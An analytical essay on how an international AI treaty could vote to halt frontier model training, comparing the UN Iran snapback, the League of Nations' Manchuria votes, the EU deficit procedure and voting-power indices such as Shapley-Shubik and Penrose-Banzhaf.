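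Russia agreed to the investigation before anyone knew what the investigators would find, then vetoed its renewal once they had blamed an ally. The veto ended the investigation because the team's mandate was temporary and the Council had to renew it. If an AI treaty creates a permanent testing body at the start, the body won't need a later vote to continue.

### How the Iran snapback turns the veto around

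The other way to deal with a veto is to leave it in place and change what the Council votes on. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The other parties wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, without giving Russia or China a chance to veto them. UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) provides for this in a procedure that diplomats call the snapback:

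1. A state that is party to the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another party. A 30-day clock starts.
2. Any Council member may propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody has done so within 10 days, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote before the 30 days are over.
3. The resolution needs nine votes and no veto.
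4. If the Council does not adopt it, the provisions of six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day.
5. If the state that complained reports in time that the problem is solved, the relief continues.

Russia could have vetoed new sanctions on Iran under an ordinary vote. Here, the sanctions return unless the Council adopts a resolution to continue relief. Russia would have needed eight other votes for that resolution, and the United States, Britain or France could still have vetoed it. Refusing to vote would not have stopped the sanctions from returning.

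On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany started the countdown to restoring UN sanctions on Iran. On 8 September, South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency, introduced the required draft resolution to continue sanctions relief (Security Council Report, 2025). On 19 September, only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it, while nine members voted against and Guyana and South Korea abstained (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*).

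The sanctions relief fell five votes short, so no veto decided the result. The reversal still mattered because a new sanctions resolution backed by the same nine members would have had just enough votes to pass, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

On 26 September Russia and China proposed extending the whole arrangement by six months. The proposal failed by the same tally of 4 to 9, with 2 abstentions. The sanctions returned the next day.

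### An outcome that two permanent members reject

Russia, China and Iran do not accept that the sanctions returned. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," Russia's representative told the Council, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Iran's foreign minister called any attempt to revive the sanctions null and void.

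They object to the complaint that started the countdown to restoring UN sanctions. Russia argued that the three European governments had skipped the deal's own dispute procedure and broken its terms themselves. Iran argued that the American withdrawal in 2018 had already nullified the deal, as JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reports. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, so Russia and China say that UN sanctions on Iran ended permanently on that date.

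The resolution names nobody to rule on whether a complaint is valid, so in practice other states and UN officials have settled the question by recognising a complaint or refusing to. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members refused to recognise its right to do so, and the UN did not treat the sanctions as restored. In 2025 the UN Secretariat did treat them as restored and put the sanctions list back online, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

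In 2026 the sanctions are in force for states that recognise them, but the UN has almost no means of supervising them. The sanctions committee decides by consensus. It held no meetings in its first nine months, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), but it considered 13 requests for exemptions from the freeze on Iranian assets and objected to none. Each time, Russia and China wrote to deny that the committee existed. They also apparently blocked an American update to the sanctions list and all eight candidates for the panel of experts that was meant to investigate violations.

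The dispute spread to Council business unrelated to Iran. By August the Council had gone eight months without agreeing who would lead any of its committees for the year, the longest such delay in its history, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026). Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group told Massoud that Russia, with implicit Chinese support, was retaliating for the return of the sanctions.

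In March and again in June, 11 members voted to hold a meeting about the sanctions, and the two votes against could not block either meeting because the votes were procedural. But the committee has had no agreed report to present, because reports also need consensus. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) concludes that the committee cannot exercise effective oversight.

On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the expert panel on Iran sanctions by a year. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The panel had never had any members, because the Council had to approve them by consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). A monitoring team of willing states could replace the panel, as one had replaced the UN's experts on North Korea after Russia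 vetoed their mandate in 2024 (Associated Press, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). By October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

China and Russia, two of Iran's most important partners, also don't take part in the sanctions. The Soufan Center (2025) reported that China had said it would keep buying Iranian oil even after a snapback, and put Chinese refiners' purchases at more than 1.5 million barrels a day. An editorial from VOA, the American government's broadcaster, accuses Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 in breach of the restored sanctions. The sanctions' own effect on Iran is hard to isolate because the United States and Israel went to war with it in February.

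The snapback restored the legal obligation over the opposition of two veto holders, as its drafters intended. But it could not make them comply, and it did not cover the later decisions needed to make the sanctions work.

### The same reversal in an AI treaty

In an AI treaty, the halt would replace the sanctions and permission to train would replace the relief. Members would agree on the exact terms of a halt when they joined, then suspend those terms. A report that a system had reached the trigger would start a 30-day clock, and the council would vote on whether to let training continue.

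Suppose the fifteen-seat council needed ten votes to decide and, unlike in the MIRI draft, each of its five permanent members had a veto.

| What the members want | Result if they vote on adopting a finding | Result if they vote on letting training continue |
|---|---|---|
| Only the United States opposes a halt | No halt | Halt |
| The United States and China oppose a halt, and the other thirteen want one | No halt | Halt |
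| Only one elected member wants a halt | No halt | Training continues |
| Only China wants a halt | No halt | Halt |
| The council never votes | No halt | Halt |

The reversal removes the accused state's power to block a halt, but it lets any permanent member impose one by vetoing permission to train. Even if the halt covered frontier training everywhere, a permanent member that does little of it, such as Russia, could impose one and lose little. The Iran deal let a single government start the process. Here, an independent report should be required first, as it is under reverse consensus.

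The United States and China might not agree to this. They and Russia accepted the snapback in 2015, when the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2231, but the sanctions would fall on Iran, which had no veto. Under the resolution, the deal also sets no precedent for any other state. With an AI treaty, the two leading developer states would have to accept in advance that a halt could apply to them. Russia's foreign minister called the snapback a "trap", according to CBS News, even though it was aimed at another country.

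If they did agree, the drafters would have to prevent the obstruction that followed in Iran's case. The treaty should name an official who certifies that a complaint is valid, and the countdown should continue while anyone disputes its validity. The testers and inspectors should take office before a halt begins and stay until it ends. If members cannot agree on who chairs a committee, the post could rotate automatically.

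The veto should also not apply to votes on lifting a halt. Once the Iran sanctions returned, lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

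## Deciding whether the accused state may vote

An accused state without a veto still has an ordinary vote in its own case unless the treaty removes it. If the decision requires consensus, that one vote can block the finding. The League of Nations handled one dispute first under a rule that counted the accused state's vote and then under a rule that did not.

### Japan and Manchuria

In September 1931 the Japanese army began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China. The Council of the League of Nations took up the matter under Article 11 of the League's founding treaty, the Covenant. Article 11 covered any war or threat of war but had no voting rule of its own, so Article 5 applied. Article 5 required "the agreement of all the Members of the League represented at the meeting" (US State Department, *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*). China and Japan both sat on the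 14-member Council. If either had not, Article 4 would have given it a seat and a vote while the Council discussed the dispute.

On 24 October 1931 the Council voted on a resolution asking Japan to withdraw its troops to the zone around its railway before 16 November. Thirteen members voted yes and Japan voted no. Seán Lester, the Irish delegate, told his government that the resolution did not bind the parties, though he thought Japan had suffered "a heavy moral defeat" (Lester (1931), in *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe*). According to *The Report of the Assembly of the League of Nations* (1933), a legal commentary, the Council's president declared the resolution adopted "unanimously except for one vote", but the League later treated it as not adopted.

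Under Article 15, the dispute then moved to the Assembly, where all members sat. An Assembly report had full force if every Council member and a majority of the other members agreed to it, not counting the parties to the dispute.

| | October 1931 | February 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Article 11, with unanimity including the parties | Article 15, without the parties' votes |
| Proposal | Japan should withdraw by 16 November | Japan should withdraw, and members should not recognise its puppet state in Manchuria |
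| Votes | 13–1 | 42–1, with Siam abstaining and 13 members absent or not voting |
| Result | Not adopted | Adopted |

Time's *The League Crushing Verdict* explains that in 1933 the clerk called on China and Japan and recorded their votes, but these did not count toward the result. The other votes were 41 to 0, so the Assembly's president declared the report unanimous.

The second rule gave the League an official verdict, but Japan did not withdraw its troops. On the day of the vote, its army was attacking another Chinese province, Jehol. Article 15 obliged members only to refrain from war against a party that complied with the report. Japan's delegates walked out, and a month later Japan gave notice that it would leave the League. The second rule was also slow, since the Assembly adopted its report 16 months after the Council's failed vote.

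### France and Germany vote on each other

The EU's procedure for excessive budget deficits is closer to an AI trigger because it starts from a numerical limit. Governments must keep their deficits at or below 3% of GDP. The European Commission examines the figures and makes recommendations, roughly as testers would under an AI treaty. National finance ministers then vote in the Council.

Under the treaty as it stood in 2003, the Council first decided whether a state had an excessive deficit, then recommended how to correct it. If the state did too little, the Council could say so, give it formal notice to act and eventually fine it. The state had no vote on the recommendations or any later decision, and each of these needed two-thirds of the other states' weighted votes. It could still vote on whether its deficit was excessive, until the Lisbon Treaty removed that vote in 2009.

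The Council found excessive deficits in Germany in January 2003 and in France in June. By November the Commission had concluded that neither was doing enough. It asked the Council to confirm this and to give both countries notice, the last step before fines. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. States outside the euro, such as Britain, could vote on whether the two had done enough but not on the notice.

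On 25 November all four of the Commission's recommendations failed. The Council instead adopted softer conclusions, which put both procedures on hold and gave each country an extra year, until 2005. The table shows the votes on France and each country's weight at the time. France, Germany, Italy and Britain each had ten votes.

| Proposal on France | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Votes needed if Germany were excluded too | Votes in favour without Germany |
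|---|---|---|---|---|
| France has not done enough | 52 of 77 | 37 | 45 of 67 | 37 |
| Give France notice | 40 of 60 | 30 | 34 of 50 | 30 |
| Softer conclusions | 40 of 60 | 40 | 34 of 50 | 30 |

The counts in Germany's case were the same, with France voting instead of Germany. Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, blame the failure mainly on "the mutual backing of the accused and prospective deficit delinquents". The vote counts partly support this. If the Council had excluded both countries from both cases, the Commission's recommendations would still have failed, because Italy, Portugal, Ireland and Luxembourg did not support them. But the softer conclusions would also have failed, because they passed with no votes to spare and ten of their 40 votes came from the other accused state.

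A treaty can bar a state that is already under examination from voting, but it can hardly bar every "prospective" delinquent, meaning every government that expects to be examined next.

The Commission took the Council to court. In *Commission v Council* (2004), the Court of Justice of the European Communities ruled that the failed votes were not decisions, so there was nothing to annul, and that a missed deadline did not legally count as an implied decision. The court did annul the softer conclusions, because the Council had changed its earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission and under the wrong voting rule.

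France and Germany still got their extra year. The Commission accepted 2005 as the deadline because both governments had planned their budgets around the Council's conclusions before the court annulled them. Daniel Gros, an economist, told VOA that the Council still made the final decision on fines. A court under an AI treaty could similarly strike down an improvised deal between members, but if they failed to adopt a finding, only a default written into the treaty could supply one.

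### The reversed majority since 2011

The EU introduced such a default in 2011, during the euro debt crisis. If the Council decides that a euro country has not taken effective action on its deficit, the Commission recommends a fine. The fine stands unless a qualified majority of the other euro governments rejects it within ten days. Under a separate treaty signed in 2012, euro governments also promised to support the Commission's other proposals in deficit cases unless a qualified majority of the governments was opposed.

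This would have made a difference in 2003. Opponents of giving France notice had 30 votes, enough to stop a proposal that needed 40 but not enough to reject one. But Belgium and Greece supported the notice and then voted for the softer conclusions. If they had joined the opponents in rejecting the notice, the opponents would have had exactly the 40 votes they needed. With Germany excluded as well, they would have had 30 of the 34 needed. The reversal therefore protects a finding much better if the treaty also stops accused states from voting on each other.

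So far the reversed rule has mostly moved the decision to an earlier stage. In July 2016 the Council decided that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. The Commission then had to recommend fines. It set them at zero, and the Council let the recommendation stand. The EU suspended its deficit limits during the pandemic and began opening new procedures in 2024. In mid-2025 the Council opened one against Austria and decided that Romania had not taken effective action.

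The Council opened an excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria in July 2026 (Bonini, *Bulgaria, il Consiglio UE avvia la procedura per deficit eccessivo*, 2026). On 24 November the Commission proposed to fine it. The fine would be the first in the euro area (Ionescu, *Din cauza deficitului bugetar, Bulgaria riscă să bifeze o premieră negativă*, 2026). The Commission also proposed tougher steps against Hungary, which does not use the euro, and suspended the procedures against the eight other countries under examination, including France and Italy (ACTMedia, *European Commission suspends procedure on excessive deficit in Romania's case*, 2026). Bulgaria's prime minister, Roumen Radev, called the proposed fine unfair because other countries were also failing to reduce their deficits (The Sofia Globe, *PM Radev says EC's proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit*, 2026).

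The first proposed fine is for one of the EU's smaller economies, which is suspicious but does not prove favouritism. The Commission judged the French and Italian draft budgets for 2027 compliant, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026). It judged Germany's to be at risk of breaking the rules.

The 3% limit also leaves more room for judgment than it seems to. Bulgaria reported a deficit of 3.1% for 2025 and the EU's statistics office put it at 3.5%, but the Commission counted it as within the limit because of an exemption for defence spending (The Sofia Globe's *EC recommends opening excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria* (2026)). Germany also avoided a procedure in November 2026 because of an exemption, the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported. An AI treaty with a reversed vote would put similar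 pressure on whoever decides which test results count.

### Two exclusions that states rarely use

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" on Security Council decisions about settling the dispute peacefully (quoted in Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love (2024), *Voting rights in treaties*). Governments have largely ignored this rule, though Council members sometimes followed it in the early years. Britain abstained in 1947 when the Council considered its dispute with Albania over mines in the Corfu Channel, and Argentina did so in 1960 over Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann.

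The abstention rule has been easy to avoid since then. A government can argue that a conflict is a "situation" rather than a "dispute". The Charter also doesn't specify who decides whether a state is a party, and the permanent members all have a reason not to demand that the others abstain. In February 2022, 11 members voted for a resolution against Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia vetoed it. Norway argued that Russia should have abstained, but the veto stood.

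The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia, normally decides by consensus. In January 1992 its members agreed that they could act without the consent of a state responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments. Diplomats call this "consensus minus one". The members used it that July to suspend Yugoslavia.

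They have not used it against Russia, partly because Belarus, Russia's ally, could object. Excluding the accused state's vote from a consensus rule is of little use if even one ally can still block the decision. The exception also covers only political steps outside the territory of the state concerned, so an AI treaty that copied it could not be used to order a halt inside that territory.

### When exclusion would change an AI finding

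If a finding needs ten votes on the fifteen-seat council, excluding one accused state does not change the result, because the finding still needs ten votes from the other 14 members. Exclusion can change the result if the treaty requires a share of the votes cast. Suppose nine members vote yes, five vote no and one abstains. The finding fails under a two-thirds rule, because nine of 14 votes is 64%. If one of the five opponents is the accused state and is excluded, the finding passes with nine of 13 votes, or 69%.

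Excluding the accused state also matters if a finding stands unless enough members reject it, since the accused state's vote would otherwise count towards the rejection. Exclusion would not work in the US–China draft, because the council has only two members and removing the accused state would leave its main rival to decide alone.

Suppose testers report in the same month that an American system and a Chinese system have both crossed the capability threshold. If the treaty bars each state from voting only on its own case, each can vote on the other's, as France and Germany did. Although the United States and China are rivals, each would have a reason to vote against the finding on the other if a single finding halted frontier training everywhere.

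The safer rule is to exclude both states from both votes and reduce the number of votes needed in proportion. In the jury model, a ten-vote rule detects only 42% of true crossings if both states always vote no. If neither votes and two-thirds of the remaining thirteen is enough, the detection rate rises to 65% and the false alarm rate is 0.4%.

Excluding an accused state from votes on other cases would tempt governments to accuse a rival just to take away its vote. To prevent this, a state should lose its vote only when independent testers report that the threshold has been crossed, not when another state alleges it.

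A treaty could not sensibly bar the accused state's allies from voting, because alliances vary in strength and a list of disqualified allies would start a second dispute before the first was over. The treaty could instead require members to explain their votes in public. EU leaders tried something similar in 1997, when they invited the Council to publish its reasons and each country's vote whenever it declined to act on a Commission recommendation. The Council still did not adopt the Commission's recommendations in 2003, so publicity is probably a weak restraint on governments with a strong interest in the result.

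It may be unclear which state is the accused one when a developer operates in several countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, and a developer can train a model in a third country. Excluding from the vote every state where the developer has an office or data centre could remove much of the council. If the treaty excluded only the state where training took place, a company could train its model abroad, and its home government could still vote.

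A workable test would be to count a state as a party if its government has the legal power to stop the developer from training or releasing the system. For Google DeepMind, this would probably mean both Britain and the United States. The treaty should require developers to register those states in advance, and it should name an official to settle doubtful cases. Otherwise, members could argue at length about which states are parties, as they have under the UN Charter.

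### Speaking without voting

The argument for excluding the accused state from the vote is the old legal principle that nobody should judge their own case. Its vote to clear its own developer adds little information, because it would probably vote the same way whatever the tests showed. But it may know more than anyone else about the system, and it may have found a mistake in the tests. The other members therefore need to hear from it even if they do not count its vote.

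Article 15 of the Covenant is a useful model. Under it, each party submitted a statement of its case "with all the relevant facts and papers", and any Council member could publish its own conclusions. An AI treaty could similarly let the accused state see the test report, question the testers, submit its own results and attach a dissent to the finding. These rights need short, fixed deadlines, or the accused state could use them to delay the decision.

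Excluding only the accused state may also be unfair if its accuser is a competitor. Article 15 excluded both the accuser and the accused, so neither China's vote nor Japan's counted. In an AI case, the United States could get round such a rule by having an ally make the accusation. Starting every case from an independent report would deal with this better, though the accused state's rivals could still vote.

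| Role of the accused state | Where it has applied | Main weakness for an AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Votes like any other member | League Council under Article 11 | Can stop the finding alone if the rule is consensus |
| Votes on the finding but not on later measures | EU until 2009 | Little protection if the finding itself starts the halt |
| Speaks but does not vote | EU since 2009 | Another accused state or an ally can protect it |
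| Neither the accused state nor its accuser has a vote that counts | League Assembly under Article 15 | An ally can make the accusation instead |
| No state with a reported system votes on any current case | Untested | A mistaken report could cost a state its vote |

The main drawback of excluding the accused state is that a leading developer state may refuse to join, or may leave after a vote it could not take part in, as Japan did. Japan's exit is weak evidence that exclusion drives states out, because Japan objected to the verdict and would presumably have objected to the same verdict even if its vote had counted. Still, a government has to persuade its legislature to accept the treaty, and it will be hard to defend a clause that takes away the country's vote when it most wants one.

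Drafters can limit that drawback by excluding the accused state only where its vote could affect the result. If a finding needs a fixed number of votes, such as ten, and only one state is accused, they can let that state vote. They should exclude it when the treaty requires consensus or a share of the votes cast, and in any vote to reject a finding. In those cases the clerk could still call on the accused state and record its vote without counting it, as the League did with Japan's.

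## Calculating who can block a finding

Excluding the accused state can give another member the power to block a finding, sometimes without anyone noticing. A drafter can identify who would gain this power by counting the combinations of states that can pass a finding. It helps to start with a simpler model, in which states differ only in how much evidence they need.

### Ranking states by the evidence they need

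Suppose all fifteen governments on the council read the same test report and agree on the probability *p* that the system has reached the trigger. If a government rates the harm of a false alarm at *F* and the harm of a missed crossing at *M*, it should vote for the finding when

*p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A government that considers a false alarm four times as bad as a missed crossing therefore needs to be 80% sure that the threshold has been crossed, while one that considers a missed crossing four times as bad as a false alarm needs to be only 20% sure.

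As the evidence gets stronger, governments come to support the finding in order, from the one that needs the least evidence to the one that needs the most. The decisive state is the one whose vote brings the total to the required number. The table assumes, for illustration, that the governments' requirements are evenly spaced, from a probability of 1/16 for the first to 15/16 for the last.

| Rule on the fifteen-seat council | Decisive state | Probability it needs | States needed to block a finding |
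|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse consensus | 1st | 6% | 15 |
| Two-thirds must vote to reject | 6th | 38% | 10 |
| Simple majority | 8th | 50% | 8 |
| Two-thirds | 10th | 63% | 6 |
| Three-quarters | 12th | 75% | 4 |
| Consensus | 15th | 94% | 1 |

If the United States ranks fifteenth, the tenth state decides the outcome under a two-thirds rule, whether the United States needs a probability of 94% or would never accept a halt. Under consensus, a finding would require a probability of 94% in the first case and be impossible in the second.

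The order in which countries would accept a halt changes from case to case. China, for example, might accept a halt for an American developer early but resist one that covered frontier training everywhere.

A veto changes which state is decisive. Under the UN Security Council's rule of nine votes and five vetoes, the decisive state is the ninth to be convinced by the evidence or the most demanding permanent member, whichever is convinced later. Under a snapback, where continued training needs ten votes and no veto, a halt begins as soon as the evidence convinces either a sixth state or the least demanding permanent member.

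In the political scientist George Tsebelis's *veto-player theory*, a veto player is anyone who can stop a change from the status quo. Adding a veto player makes change harder only if the new player would block something that the existing ones would accept. For example, a British veto would make no difference in a case where the United States also had a veto and needed more evidence than Britain. It could be decisive in a case about a system built in London, if Britain needed more evidence than the United States there.

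In this theory, the treaty's default outcome is the status quo, so every member is a veto player under both consensus and reverse consensus.

### Counting swings

The ranking model requires a guess about each government's position. *Power indices* avoid this by averaging over every possible position, so they measure the power that the rules alone give each member.

A coalition is a set of states that vote yes. A council with *n* members has 2ⁿ possible coalitions, including the empty one. The number of winning coalitions is ω. A member has a *swing* in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member, and ηᵢ is the number of swings that member *i* has.

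| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose-Banzhaf index | ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹ | How often member *i*'s vote changes the result |
| Coleman's power to prevent action | ηᵢ / ω | The share of winning coalitions that *i* could defeat by leaving |
| Coleman's power to initiate action | ηᵢ / (2ⁿ − ω) | The share of losing coalitions that *i* could turn into winning ones by joining |
| Coleman's power of the whole body to act | ω / 2ⁿ | The share of all coalitions that win |
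| Shapley-Shubik index | Σ (*s* − 1)! (*n* − *s*)! / *n*! | How often *i* is decisive if states join in a random order |

The sum in the last row runs over all of member *i*'s swings, and *s* is the size of the winning coalition, including *i*.

Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, took their index from game theory. The index is close to the ranking model because, as Napel (2017) describes it in *Voting Power*, the most enthusiastic members join a proposal first, and the decisive member is the least enthusiastic one whose support the proposal needs. The Shapley-Shubik index gives every possible ranking the same weight, while the Penrose-Banzhaf index gives the same weight to every coalition.

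Coleman's power to prevent action is the most useful of these for questions about blocking. It equals 100% if and only if a member has a veto. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) points out that the distinction between preventing and initiating action matters only when a decision needs more than a simple majority. Most proposed rules for AI findings require more than a simple majority.

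### Five states with unequal votes

Suppose a council has five members, A to E, with 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 votes. The members can form 32 coalitions, including the empty one. If a finding needs 67 of the 100 votes, eight coalitions win: ABC, ABD, ABCD, ABCE, ABDE, ACDE, BCDE and all five together.

A belongs to seven of these, and six of them would lose without it. The exception is the full council, because the other four members can still win with their 70 votes. A's Penrose-Banzhaf index is therefore 6/16, or 38%. Its power to prevent action is 6/8, or 75%, and its power to initiate action is 6/24, or 25%. In the Shapley-Shubik index, each of A's two swings in a coalition of three counts for 2! × 2! / 5!, or 1/30, and each of its four swings in a coalition of four counts for 3! × 1! / 5!, or 1/20. These add up to 27%.

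The next table gives each state's power to prevent action under three requirements, and then under a 67% rule with A excluded.

| State and votes | 51 votes needed | 67 votes needed | 85 votes needed | 67% needed, A excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 30 | 60% | 75% | 100% | No vote |
| B, 25 | 47% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| C, 20 | 33% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| D, 15 | 20% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| E, 10 | 20% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
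| Winning coalitions | 15 of 32 | 8 of 32 | 3 of 32 | 4 of 16 |

If a finding needs 51 votes, D and E have equal power, although D has 50% more votes than E. If it needs 67, A and B have equal power, and so do C and D. If it needs 85, A, B and C each have a veto, although the treaty doesn't mention one. The United States has a similar unwritten veto at the IMF.

A state has such a hidden veto if its votes exceed the total minus the number required. When 85 votes are required, a state needs more than 15 to have a veto, so D, with 15, is one vote short. If the requirement rose to 86, D would have a veto too.

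The other measures follow a different pattern. Each cell below gives, in percent, the Penrose-Banzhaf index, the Shapley-Shubik index and the power to initiate action, in that order.

| State | 51 votes needed | 67 votes needed | 85 votes needed | 67% needed, A excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 / 35 / 53 | 38 / 27 / 25 | 19 / 30 / 10 | No vote |
| B | 44 / 27 / 41 | 38 / 27 / 25 | 19 / 30 / 10 | 50 / 50 / 33 |
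| C | 31 / 18 / 29 | 25 / 18 / 17 | 19 / 30 / 10 | 25 / 17 / 17 |
| D | 19 / 10 / 18 | 25 / 18 / 17 | 6 / 5 / 3 | 25 / 17 / 17 |
| E | 19 / 10 / 18 | 13 / 10 / 8 | 6 / 5 / 3 | 25 / 17 / 17 |

A's Penrose-Banzhaf index falls from 56% to 19% as the requirement rises from 51 to 85, even though A gains a veto, the power to block any finding alone. The index falls because so few coalitions win at 85 that A's vote rarely changes the outcome. Used alone, the index could mislead a negotiator into thinking that a higher requirement only weakens A.

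### How exclusion creates a veto

When A is the accused state and does not vote, 70 votes remain, and a finding needs 67% of them, or 46.9. C, D and E have only 45 together, so B can veto any finding against A, although it had no veto when all five states voted.

If A was certain to vote no, excluding it and reducing the requirement in proportion is still better than letting it vote, because only B can then block the finding alone. If A voted no and 67 votes were needed, the finding would require all four of the others, so any of them could block it.

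But B may be the wrong state to have this power. If A and B are the two leading developer states, each can veto findings against the other, and they can protect each other as France and Germany did in 2003. Excluding both from the vote when testers have reported on both systems, as suggested for equal votes, leaves C, D and E with 45 votes, and a finding then requires 30.15. C and E together have only 30 and D and E have 25, so C and D each have a veto.

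Under the 67% rule, excluding any one of the five states gives a veto to the remaining state with the most votes. If E is excluded, this happens only because 67% is two-thirds rounded up. A then has 30 of the 90 remaining votes and the others have 60, which is exactly two-thirds but less than 67%. A would have no veto if the treaty required "two-thirds" instead.

The treaty could remove B's veto when A is excluded by lowering the requirement to 64% of the remaining votes, which C, D and E could just reach. Giving states equal votes largely avoids the problem. If one member of the fifteen-seat council is excluded, a two-thirds majority of the other 14 is ten, so it would still take five states to block a finding.

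### The fifteen-seat council and the Security Council

Both bodies have fifteen members, so each has 32,768 possible coalitions. On the fifteen-seat council, exactly half of them can pass a finding under a simple majority. If a finding needs ten votes, 4,944 can pass it, or 15%.

In the Security Council, a winning coalition needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. Of all possible coalitions, 848, or 2.6%, qualify. This count treats an abstention by a permanent member as a no, which makes the rule look somewhat stricter than it is.

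Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, described the original Security Council as nearly immobilised. It had eleven members and required seven votes, and 2.8% of possible coalitions could pass a decision. Coleman found that enlarging the Council reduced its power to act even more.

The permanent members have almost all the power on the Shapley-Shubik index. An elected member is decisive only if it comes ninth in the order, after all five permanent members and three elected ones. The number of such orders, divided by the number of all orders, is

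C(9, 3) × 8! × 6! / 15! ≈ 0.19%.

The ten elected members therefore have 1.9% of the power between them, and the permanent members have 98.1%, or 19.6% each. According to Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*, the permanent members had 98.7% before the enlargement. The enlargement slightly increased the elected members' combined power but reduced each one's share, because more members now divide it.

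The Penrose-Banzhaf index, rescaled so that all members' power adds up to 100%, gives the permanent members only 83%. Both indices show a large inequality, but a negotiator for an elected member would much rather quote the elected members' combined share as 17% than as the 1.9% given by the other index.

The 2.6% figure is not the chance that a resolution passes. Hosli, Moody and colleagues (2011) note in *Squaring the Circle?* that votes against are rare in the Security Council because members bargain first and usually don't hold a vote they expect to fail. A low figure means that supporters have more bargaining to do, and an AI finding may be too urgent to wait for it.

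### Objections to the indices

The main objection is that the indices assume governments vote at random. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) argued in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* that the indices either ignore what governments want or include it in ways that give unstable results. They also argued that no index can measure the power to set the agenda. This matters for AI because a Director-General who has no vote scores zero on every index but can stop a decision by refusing to propose it. The indices also leave out a developer that withholds its model.

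The economist Max Albert made a similar criticism in 2003. Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, summarises it as the complaint that the indices assume random, independent votes with equal chances of yes and no. Leech agrees that real voting doesn't work this way but replies that the assumption was never meant to describe it, as the inventors of the indices said themselves. On this view, the indices help people design a voting rule before anyone knows which issues will come up, and predicting actual votes is a separate task that needs data on how members behave.

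Leech's best example of a vote with no power requires no assumptions about how governments behave. From 1958 to 1972, France, West Germany and Italy each had four votes in the Council of the European Economic Community, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 votes. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other countries' votes in favour totalled exactly 11, which was impossible because each of those countries had an even number of votes. Any AI treaty with weighted votes should be checked for the same mistake.

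Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss assumption on American and European elections. If voters decided independently, percentage margins would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters (an exponent of −0.5), so large states would have much closer elections than small ones. In presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, margins shrank far more slowly with state size, with an exponent of about −0.16. When the researchers removed national swings and shuffled congressional districts between states at random, the exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what the assumption predicts. The assumption had therefore failed because votes are correlated within states and across the country.

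A council of fifteen governments is much smaller than an electorate of millions, and the square-root rule is not at issue in it. But the result is still a warning, because the governments' votes would also be correlated if they relied on the same test report.

*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment that seems to point the other way. People with different blocks of votes bargained in supervised chat rooms, and two standard indices reflected the power they turned out to have. But the experiment deliberately reduced political influences other than vote trading. It shows that the indices can work when members have no fixed loyalties, but the United States, China and their allies would have them.

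A more philosophical defence rests on the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when there is no known reason to prefer one. Felsenthal, Machover and Leech (*In Defence of Voting Power Analysis*) describe this principle as one of Albert's main targets. Gould and Rablen (*Equitable representation in councils*, 2016) defend using it for the Security Council because it isolates the inequality that comes from the rules themselves.

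Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, object that the answer depends on how one divides up the possible states of the world. The figures below show how much this matters for the fifteen-seat council. The first column assumes that each government independently votes yes or no with equal probability. The second assumes that governments read the same report and differ only in how much evidence they need, with each government's requirement and the strength of the report drawn at random from the same scale.

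| Rule for fifteen members | Findings that pass if votes are coin tosses | Findings that pass if all read the same report |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 50% | 50% |
| Two-thirds | 15% | 38% |
| Three-quarters | 1.8% | 25% |
| Nine votes and five vetoes | 2.6% | 16% |
| Consensus | 0.003% | 6% |

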